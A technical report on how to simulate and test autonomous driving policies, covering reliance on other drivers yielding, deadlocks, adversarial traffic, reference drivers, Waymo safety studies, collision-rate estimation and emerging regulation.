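Suppose a policy makes 10,000 merges, and 5 per cent of them, or 500, work only if the other driver cooperates. If 99 per cent of drivers yield, 5 conflicts remain unresolved, compared with 50 if 90 per cent yield. The table adds a second policy that needs cooperation in only 1 per cent of its merges.

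| Drivers who yield | Unresolved conflicts, policy needing cooperation in 5% of merges | Unresolved conflicts, policy needing it in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 |

The two policies look equally safe in traffic that always yields, although one relies five times as often as the other on drivers giving way. When a driver doesn't yield, the policy may still avoid a crash by braking or dropping back. The tester should check whether it does by rerunning the 500 merges with drivers who refuse to yield.

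The share of drivers who yield is unknown for most manoeuvres and probably varies from place to place. A robotaxi passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that "In Wuhan, drivers won't necessarily yield to you". Testers should therefore report results for a range of yielding rates instead of just one. They should also report how many merges needed cooperation, which they can estimate from the braking each merge required of the other driver.

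Sorting failures by cause can also reveal that a policy depends on other vehicles giving way. The Tartu researchers sorted 56 failures of their policies in Waymax, where the other vehicles were IDM cars.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle | 20% |
| The ego vehicle drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| Its rear end hit the road edge as it turned away | 14% |
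| It hit a vehicle that braked ahead or came from the side | 14% |
| It left too little room when passing | 13% |
| It entered another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

Only the lane invasions, about six of the 56 failures, are clearly strategic, because the policy moved into a space where another car had to make room. Some of them ended in rear-end collisions, which many fault rules would excuse. Some of the collisions with braking cars may also be strategic, if the policy had learned to count on other vehicles to keep moving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* concludes that its policies rely too heavily on cooperation, which fits these cases, but most of the failures have simpler causes.

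A policy can also rely on pedestrians. The Tartu policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the policy stopped in 14 per cent, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent and passed behind them in 71 per cent. The researchers count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent. But passing behind someone is safe only if they keep walking, and a pedestrian on a fixed path always does. A real person who notices the car may stop or step back into its way, so the tester should repeat these runs with a pedestrian who hesitates halfway.

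### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, varies driver behaviour systematically. It has 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 interactive ones, all from Waymo's recordings. To select the interactive scenarios, they gave each recording a score:

interactivity = λ × Σ wᵢ × min(cᵢ / τᵢ, 1)

The quantities cᵢ include the number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, the number within 40 metres, and how long the time to collision stays below three seconds. Each has a weight wᵢ and a cap τᵢ that keeps a single extreme value from dominating. The factor λ is 1 if the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

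A planner scores zero for a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane. Because an unfinished trip counts as a failure, a planner cannot score well by waiting.

The eight kinds of traffic are IDM cars, SMART cars, log replay, copies of a simple self-play policy, and four groups of drivers from a second self-play network. Different reward weights make one of these groups aggressive, one normal and one cautious, and the fourth group mixes all three types. The table gives the scores out of 100 on the interactive scenarios.

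| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Replay | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| PDM-Closed | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| SMART | 28 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 24 | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| Self-play | 45 | 59 | 47 | 37 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 43 |
| Hybrid | 57 | 74 | 63 | 52 | 53 | 47 | 39 | 45 |

The hybrid uses PDM-Closed until none of its candidate paths is acceptable, and then lets the self-play policy suggest a way out.

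The self-play planner did best among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions saved across 100 billion steps of experience and found no steady improvement in its at-fault collision rate with IDM cars. Its skill still carried over to other traffic, since it outscored PDM-Closed, SMART and the IDM planner in seven of the eight kinds of traffic.

Four of the five planners had their lowest score among cautious drivers. A tester who adds only aggressive drivers to the usual IDM traffic would miss this. Publishing each planner's score in every test condition is better than publishing its average, because the hybrid's lead over the self-play planner is 15 points in replay but disappears among cautious drivers.

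BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it could not have exposed the Tartu policy's right-of-way fault. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay the log. BehaviorBench is a good test of whether a planner can handle unfamiliar drivers, but the tester has to check right-of-way and crossings separately.

### Waiting too long

One passenger in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* complained that the car "keeps letting others go". To test for this kind of excessive caution, the tester needs gaps that a competent driver would use, and cars and pedestrians that go first whenever the ego vehicle slows. The tester counts the usable gaps the policy did not take and measures how long it waited.

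The test should include a car behind the ego vehicle, because hesitation can surprise the driver following it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Excessive caution is an unlikely explanation for half of those 48, because the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, but in 13 others the Waymo was moving. The review attributes most of the crashes to human error, and the counts do not show whether hesitation contributed. Still, a developer should rerun such rear-end crashes with a following driver who reacts late, rather than dismiss them as the other driver's fault.

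The Tartu policy became blocked in 17 per cent of its CARLA scenarios. Sometimes it stopped in the middle of a tight turn. Other times it pulled out to pass a vehicle ahead and met an oncoming car, both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. The oncoming car was scripted and had no rule for ending the standoff, so the traffic model was partly at fault. But human drivers also sometimes wait for the other car to move, and a policy needs a way to resolve the standoff when they do.

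This test is more informative with three versions of the oncoming driver. The policy should go if the driver waits indefinitely, stay put if the driver sets off after three seconds, and reverse or pull in if necessary when the driver has a car behind and cannot back up. The simulation also has to run long enough for the tester to tell a standoff from a sensible pause, and 15 seconds may be too short.

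### Rewinding a failed run

After a failed run, the tester can rewind a few seconds and try driving differently. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. It starts with a self-play policy whose driving style depends on its reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenarios, this policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of runs and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent.

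During training, the simulator saves its complete state every half second. The policy also produces a running estimate of how much reward it can still expect. When a run fails, CounterPlay looks for the latest saved moment, up to six seconds back, at which this estimate was at least

threshold = V_max − 0.5 × (V_max − V_f)

where V_max is the highest estimate in that period and V_f the estimate at the failure. If the two are 0.8 and 0.2, the retry starts from the last saved moment with an estimate of at least 0.5.

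From there, the same policy drives again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react. A retry is accepted only if the policy reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road unless it also did so, at least as early, in the original run. The retry must also succeed when repeated with new random numbers, as 88 per cent of the selected retries did. The policy then learns to drive in its normal style as it did in the accepted retries.

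The retrained policy completed 45.9 per cent of the runs in which the original had run out of time, compared with 4.9 per cent after the same amount of ordinary self-play. Its average score rose from 58.5 to 66.6. At-fault collisions fell from 3.75 to 2.57 per cent, though ordinary self-play reduced them further, to 2.17 per cent.

However, a policy can time out without being deadlocked. Episodes last only 9.1 seconds and the goals come from the recordings, so driving more slowly than the human did can be enough. Wei and colleagues show cases in which the policy barely moved, but the 23.1 per cent is not a rate of standoffs.

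The check on other vehicles is also lenient. A retry passes even if another driver has to brake as hard as the car can, as long as nobody crashes or leaves the road. Training on such retries could stop a policy from hesitating by teaching it to rely on others to yield. It is reassuring that the score rose from 55.7 to 63.5 in log replay, where other cars never brake for the policy. Wei and colleagues have not yet measured how the retrained policy affects the vehicles around it, so a developer who uses the method should repeat the merges with drivers who refuse to yield.

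A tester can find out when a run went wrong by rewinding it, without any retraining. Restarting one second before the failure gave a final score of 62.8, and restarting three seconds before gave 65.2. Retries that kept the original driving style scored only 59.8. The decisive mistake often seems to come several seconds before the failure, and repeating the last moments does little to correct it.

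### Collisions that nobody could avoid

Adversarial traffic consists of simulated drivers designed to make the policy fail. Wei and colleagues mention two methods, ADV-0 and AWM, that train a planner against this traffic. Adversarial traffic can expose a failure within a few runs, when ordinary traffic would produce it once in many thousands.

Adversarial testing can produce collisions that don't reveal a fault in the policy, because a car that swerves sideways into the ego vehicle would hit almost any driver. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when an adversarial car moves into its lane 10 metres ahead at 12 m/s. After a reaction time of one second, 2 metres of the gap remain, and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 8² / (2 × 2), or 16 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, 12 metres remain and braking at 2.7 m/s² is enough. A collision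 in the second case counts against the policy, but one in the first case counts only if a competent driver would have steered clear or slowed down earlier, for example because the other car had been drifting towards the line.

To decide this, the tester can have a reference driver take over the ego vehicle a few seconds before the conflict and see whether it avoids the collision. The reference driver must have a realistic reaction time and no information about what the adversary will do. Trying many driving styles and picking one that avoids the collision is not sufficient, since that style may only have put the vehicle somewhere else at the time. The same reference driver should succeed in repeated runs and drive acceptably in ordinary traffic, because a driver that brakes for every car in the next lane would also avoid most collisions.

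The adversary must also behave as a real road user might. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) checks this for generated encounters with pedestrians. In its scenarios, pedestrians close to the car and already slowing tend to wait, while those speeding up tend to cross. CARLA's pedestrians show no such pattern, and their probability of yielding stays below 40 per cent. In tests with them, a policy gains nothing by recognising from a person's movements that they are about to cross.

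Even a fair adversarial test does not show how often a failure would happen on the road, because the search is designed to find rare behaviour.

### When people learn that the cars yield

All the tests so far assume that the response function stays the same. But people may change how they respond once they know how self-driving cars behave, and no fixed traffic model can show this. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the problem as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but neither wants a collision.

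Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out now and would give up 100 million seconds, about three years, to avoid a collision. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 10 in 100 million, or one in 10 million. Human drivers are drunk or distracted far more often than that, so the pedestrian waits. If people come to believe that a self-driving car always stops when it has room to, they can step out in front of it whenever they like.

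Millard-Ball predicts in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that this would slow the cars in dense city centres, and that they might also cut in front of each other because the other car is sure to brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to a drive among "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Evidence from the road is suggestive but not conclusive. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. The difference remained when the cars behind were travelling at similar speeds.

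The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting Waymos' cautious driving, and recommend calibrating traffic models separately for self-driving cars. But they interpret the higher speed of the car cutting in as a sign that it was closing in on the Waymo, when by their own definition it was pulling away. The typical car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo behind it, compared with 3.8 km/h when the car behind was driven by a human, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1 against 14.4 per cent). The recordings come from a dataset published in 2021 and do not follow drivers over time, so they cannot show whether anyone's habits changed. A tester could reasonably include the shorter gaps in the range of behaviour, but should not treat them as a measured effect of learning.

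In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle, which yielded or kept going with probabilities calculated from a game of chicken. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts, but this figure partly reflects how the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point, moving it closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. For safety, the vehicle drove at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps.

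The pedestrians involved in the experiment's three emergency stops said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They took more risks because they knew somebody would stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

However, self-driving cars do not always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos that drove on when he tried to cross at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Developers also change their driving policies, so people may learn a habit that no longer works with the next software version.

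A developer can partly test for strategic failures by keeping the policy fixed while simulated pedestrians and drivers learn to minimise their own delay, with a heavy penalty for collisions. If the ego vehicle's journeys become steadily longer as the others learn, other road users can exploit its caution. The simulation cannot predict how quickly real people would learn to do this, or how many would do so. To find out, the developer has to compare logs from the same junctions month by month after the service starts, and update the traffic model when the gaps people accept begin to change.

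### Robotaxis in each other's way

Cars running the same policy already meet on public roads. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three Waymos blocked a residential dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Waymo told KTVU (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*) that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third came from the other direction and stopped.

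California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes an earlier case, from November 2024, that closely resembles the Tartu policy's standoffs. Two Waymos were waiting behind a delivery van, and a third had stopped facing them, apparently after trying to pass the van from the opposite direction. An expert interviewed for the article said that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion in a tight space.

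Copies can also block a road without facing each other. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a video of 23 Waymos queuing behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because they would not cross a double solid line to pass it. If 23 human drivers had each independently had an even chance of staying behind the van, all of them would have stayed about once in eight million cases. Copies in the same situation are likely to make the same choice, so the cars behind can repeat one car's poor decision. Almost a year earlier, the Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) had reported that Waymos would now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck. A fix that works in one situation may not work in another that looks much the same.

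These incidents show that a test with one ego vehicle is incomplete for a company that runs a fleet. The developer should also put a dozen copies of the vehicle behind the same obstruction, add more from the opposite direction, and measure how long the road stays blocked and whether an ambulance could get through. How often such blockages happen is unclear, because the reports cover individual incidents and several are based on videos shared online.

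Different companies' cars can obstruct each other too. In Austin, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). Neither company can normally run the other's policy in its own simulator. Until they agree to exchange test versions, each has to use substitutes, such as self-play drivers with a wide range of settings, and rerun encounters like this one from its own logs.

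## Using both kinds of simulation in a safety case

After running these tests, a developer still has to argue from the results that the vehicle is safe enough to release. This argument is usually a safety case, which makes specific claims about the vehicle and supports each with reasoning and evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes one standard for such cases, UL 4600, which aims to avoid unreasonable risk rather than all risk, because transport always carries some.

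No single simulation can support a claim as broad as "safe enough." The argument is easier to check if the developer divides that claim into narrower ones and says in advance which finding would defeat each one.

| Claim | Suitable test | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The new software is no worse than the old at avoiding kerbs, parked cars and other fixed objects | Log replay of the same logs with both versions | In repeated runs, only the new version hits something that could not have moved |
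| The policy copes with other drivers' mistakes | Reconstructed crashes and staged conflicts, with a reference driver for comparison | The reference driver avoids a collision that the policy does not |
| The policy does not depend on courtesy when it merges | Reactive simulation with drivers who yield, hold their speed or close the gap | Collisions or emergency braking when the other driver does not yield |
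| The policy does not block the road | Long reactive simulations with hesitant drivers and copies of the policy | Lasting standoffs, or usable gaps that the policy ignores |
| Simulated drivers respond as people do | Reruns of real encounters in which the policy was driving | Simulated drivers brake sooner or more often than the real ones did |
| Serious collisions are rarer than a stated limit | Road miles, plus simulations of what would have followed each takeover | The upper confidence bound is above the limit |

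Unless the developer specifies in advance which findings would defeat a claim, it can easily dismiss an unwelcome collision as a replay artefact and keep a pass that was just as much an artefact. The claims also depend on each other. If the simulated drivers turn out to brake sooner than real ones, the developer also loses the evidence about merging, because it came from the same simulated drivers.

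### Simulating what a takeover prevented

Waymo has described in its publications how it used both kinds of simulation. Webb and colleagues describe two ways of estimating how the software would perform with nobody at the wheel. The first is to run the software on old logs, which is fast enough for individual developers to do themselves. The second is to let it drive on public roads with a trained operator, and to simulate only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. They think neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

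Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied the second method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with an operator in the car. They report 47 contacts of any kind, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle. Twenty happened on the road and 27 only in simulation. They count two of the road contacts as simulated, because those would have been more severe if the operator had not taken over, so their totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated.

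Each simulation starts from the vehicle's position and speed at the takeover and runs the software version that was driving at the time. The simulator first checks whether the vehicle would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user, which amounts to a log replay. If so, a model of human collision avoidance controls that road user, who brakes or swerves after a response time.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator realises that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. The car behind therefore never slowed in the log, and in the replay it hits the slower simulated vehicle. The response model lets the driver behind brake. Li and colleagues did the same by rerunning their replays with reactive traffic, and most of the rear-end collisions disappeared.

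In Waymo's procedure, however, the response model can only remove or change a collision that appears in the replay. If the replay shows no overlap, the takeover counts as free of contact, even if the other driver might have responded badly. The 13-metre merge described earlier ends in a crash only if car B accelerates, so it would pass at the replay step. Simulating just a few seconds after the takeover limits this problem but does not remove it, because B's driver needs only about one second to respond.

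The published results also use a single fixed response for each situation. Suppose that in 100 takeovers, the following driver has just enough time to brake after a normal reaction. A model with one fixed response would predict no collisions, but if one driver in 20 is looking away, there would be five. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver could turn a simulated near miss into a collision, and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses. According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo uses both single-response and probabilistic models.

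In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have responded, so in the simulation the car continued on its recorded path and hit the Waymo at 29 mph after the Waymo had braked to a stop. If the driver had braked or swerved, the collision would have been milder or might not have happened. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated, so the findings about more serious events depend heavily on such assumptions.

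### Replacing a driver in a fatal crash

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, used real crashes instead of takeovers. They collected the records of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations from 72 crashes.

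In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action began the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, by obeying signals, yielding and staying in its lane. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that action. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82 per cent), made four less severe and left three unchanged, all of them crashes in which another vehicle hit its car from behind.

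Drift could have made many of these tests meaningless. If the original driver was speeding, software that keeps to the limit may reach the junction seconds after the danger has passed. Scanlon and colleagues therefore worked out how the software would drive if the other vehicle were absent, then shifted its timing so that the two vehicles would collide unless the software took avoiding action. They started the software far enough back to settle into its normal driving before the other vehicle came within sensor range.

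The other party never responds in these simulations, even if the real person braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this "generally a conservative modeling technique", because drivers often try to avoid an imminent collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) supports this. It reports that drivers in real crashes brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches, whereas two of the scenario generators it examined produce vehicles that mostly accelerate into the conflict.

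The assumption has little effect on the initiator results, since the software doesn't create the conflict. In the responder role, it probably makes most of the tests harder, but the other driver's response can also make a collision harder to avoid. In all four of the less severe collisions, another car turned left across the software's path. A driver who noticed the danger and stopped halfway through the turn would block the lane for longer. The developer would have to repeat the 39 simulations with drivers who brake, hesitate or speed up before calling 82 per cent a cautious estimate.

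Scanlon and colleagues point out that a driver's decision to turn may have depended on how the responder was driving, for example above the speed limit. If the responder had been going slower, the same driver might have turned earlier, waited, or misjudged the gap in some other way. The simulation keeps the turn and changes only the responder, so it can show how the software handles this emergency but not how often the software's own driving would lead to one.

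The sample is also small. Treating the 39 responder cases as a random sample of similar crashes gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 91 per cent for the share avoided. The interval does not account for errors in the reconstructions, because the study used a single version of nearly every crash.

### A careful driver in the ego seat

By 2026, Waymo was placing more emphasis on reactive traffic. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that replaying recorded data is insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not respond to what the vehicle does. It calls this "open-loop simulation", although it is describing log replay. Waymo says that traffic in its closed-loop simulations reacts naturally, and that it uses an AI system called the Critic to look for poor driving both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

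The lesson on simulation gives no measurements of how closely the reactions of simulated traffic match those of real drivers. More simulated miles reduce the random error in a result but leave any error in the traffic model unchanged.

To judge whether a collision was avoidable, testers need a reference driver of the kind described in the previous section. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which simulates how a careful and competent human would handle the same conflict. Its predecessor, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and mainly models when that driver would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and can simulate slowing down early enough to prevent a conflict.

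In the merge used throughout this report, ReD would replace the policy in the ego vehicle to help determine whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. A traffic model would control car B to help determine what B would have done. Even if a policy matches ReD in every emergency, the simulated drivers around it in testing may yield far too readily.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The model receives the apparent size of the other vehicle and the rate at which it grows, but cannot detect growth below a threshold. It then simulates many possible futures for that vehicle. Most of these futures follow the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks one, after which the model includes more that don't. The model accumulates a measure of surprise as events depart from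 its preferred and expected outcomes, and makes a new plan once the total reaches a limit. It evaluates only a limited number of plans, and moving the foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The reaction time therefore depends on the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) had already argued that it should, because drivers respond quickly when a car ahead brakes hard and more slowly when a danger develops gradually.

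Schumann and colleagues tested the model on a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the lane, and a car that fails to yield at a junction. They tuned its settings by hand on the first two scenarios and left them unchanged for the third, where the model also reproduced much of what people had done in a driving simulator. This is good evidence for using it as a benchmark in these kinds of emergencies. But the researchers assumed that the other vehicle does not react to the ego vehicle, so the experiments did not cover negotiation between drivers.

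Waymo suggests that the same framework could model interactions between road users. But a simulation in which every other car drove like ReD would be a poor test of merging, because it would leave out the distracted and impatient drivers who reveal when a policy relies on others to make room.

A developer that builds its own reference driver sets the standard it is judged by. Waymo has released research code for the model, so outsiders can check how demanding that standard is, but the licence is non-commercial.

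### From simulated failures to a collision rate

To estimate how often the failures found in these tests would happen on the road, a developer has to combine the results with data on how often the situation arises and how people respond. For merging, the calculation could be

collisions = merges × share that need cooperation × share of drivers who refuse × share of refusals that end in a collision

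Suppose the vehicle merges 100,000 times in a million miles and 1 per cent of those merges work only if the other driver cooperates. If 10 per cent of drivers refuse and the policy fails to escape in 2 per cent of those cases, the result is

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2 collisions per million miles

The number of merges can come from ordinary logs. Reactive simulation supplies the share of merges that need another driver's cooperation and the share of refusals that end in a collision. The share of drivers who refuse has to come from observing real people, and is usually the least certain figure. If it could be between 5 and 20 per cent, the estimate ranges from one to four collisions per million miles, and running more simulations does not narrow that range.

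A driver who refuses to yield may hold their speed or accelerate. The policy may easily avoid a collision in the first case but rarely in the second, so the developer should calculate the collision rate for each case separately and add the two.

Counting collisions in thousands of futures produced by a generative model can be misleading. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of what happens next, starting from real accident scenes half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of the futures, respectively. A tester who relied on them would have classed about nine in ten of these futures as safe.

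A third model, trained on accident videos, produced a collision in 86 per cent of the futures. But it also produced collisions in 8 per cent of the futures that started from routine clips of the same kind, far more often than ordinary driving ends in a crash. It is much better at recognising an imminent collision, but its raw output is no more usable as a collision rate.

### Checking predictions against the road

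The most direct way to check a simulation is to compare parts of it with physical tests. Webb and colleagues describe braking tests on a closed course, which show whether the simulated vehicle stops as the real one does. These tests can validate the vehicle model but not how the simulation models the people around the vehicle.

To test a traffic model's reactions, a developer can use encounters in which its own policy was driving on a public road. If the policy merged in front of a car, the log contains that driver's real response to the merge. This is R(e₁) in the earlier notation, the response missing from a log of a human's drive. The developer can rerun the encounter with the ego vehicle on its recorded path and the traffic model controlling the other car, then compare the simulated braking with the recorded braking.

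This comparison needs more than averages. If 180 of 200 real drivers braked and 20 did not, a model in which all 200 brake slightly less than those 180 did could match the average while leaving out the non-braking drivers who might cause a crash. The encounters are also a selected sample, because a policy may merge only when the other driver already seems to be yielding.

In Schwall and colleagues' data, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 14 of the 18 contacts counted as actual, but in only one of the 29 counted as simulated. Much of the difference may arise because an operator can do little about a car approaching from behind, so these collisions happen on the road rather than in simulation. But the response model may also make following drivers more attentive than they really are. Waymo could check this by running the model on the 14 real encounters. If the simulated drivers avoided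 nearly all of those collisions, the model would be unsuitable for estimating how often rear-end collisions happen.

Developers can also compare the total numbers of predicted and observed collisions for the same software over the same miles. If collisions are independent and the predicted rate is correct, the observed number follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the predicted number. The table shows the range that would contain the observed number at least 95 per cent of the time.

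| Collisions predicted | Range of observed collisions compatible with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 10 | 4 to 17 |
| 100 | 81 to 120 |

Suppose the simulation predicts 10 collisions when the true rate would produce 15 on average. The observed number would still fall between 4 and 17 about three times in four, so the developer would usually miss an error of 50 per cent. With ten times as many miles, the developer would almost always notice the same error.

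The rarest collisions are the most serious ones. Schwall and colleagues found no collisions, real or simulated, in their two highest severity classes over 6.1 million miles of driving. With no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on a rate is about three divided by the distance driven, which here is roughly one event per 2 million miles. To show that such events happen less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without any.

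Waymo has since collected far more data, and its *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. This is strong evidence about the vehicles that drove those miles. It doesn't validate Waymo's simulations, because that would require comparing the result with a prediction for the same miles. Such evidence is also available only after release, whereas a new software version or a new city needs a safety case beforehand.

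More frequent events can give an earlier warning that simulated drivers behave differently from real ones. A developer might compare how often following drivers brake harder than 3 m/s², or how often cars cut in within 10 metres. A few weeks of driving could be enough to reveal a difference. Agreement on such events is weaker evidence about crashes, which often involve unusually inattentive drivers.

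### What regulators require

The United Nations body for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), they take effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 they are not yet in force.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two sets of rules. The UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a standard that closely resembles Waymo's description of ReD. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards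 organisations to agree on how to use models like ReD.

The evidence is expected to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed two weeks before its adoption, that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For log replay, this documentation should state that the other road users cannot respond.

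Inside Global Tech's overview mentions no requirement to use reactive traffic or to validate simulated road users separately, but an assessor can apply the general credibility requirement to both. Replays alone are not suitable evidence for a manufacturer's claim that its vehicle merges safely. If the manufacturer uses reactive traffic, the result depends on the traffic model, so the assessor has good reason to ask how the developer checked that model.

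Assessors may also run their own virtual tests. Under an explanation proposed by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A toolchain limited to replay would therefore be unsuitable for checking a claim about negotiation. A guidance document on the credibility of simulations may provide more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators were still reviewing a revised version in September 2026.

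Regulation 2022/1426 sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and to have a safety management system. It also includes a credibility assessment for virtual tools, in which the manufacturer must show that a simulation is good enough for its intended use. If that use is to show how a policy interacts with other drivers, the assessment should cover the traffic model as well as the model of the brakes.

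According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, so neither kind of simulation was federally required. In January, the Department of Transportation had asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, but adopting it would require a separate decision. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation relies on a safety case and sets no single performance threshold, so a developer would still have to justify its choice of tests if the regulation were adopted.

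The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act requires a vehicle to pass a self-driving test before it can be authorised. How the test will work depends on a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government had not yet published when Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* described the new system in early 2026. Without it, developers cannot tell whether authorisation will require reactive simulation.

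Operators in Britain's pilot scheme for driverless services must also report collisions, traffic infractions and similar events within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). The scheme's list of events is based partly on the draft UN regulation. If the operator keeps the log of each event, the developer can rerun the event in simulation and check whether the simulated road users do what the real ones did.
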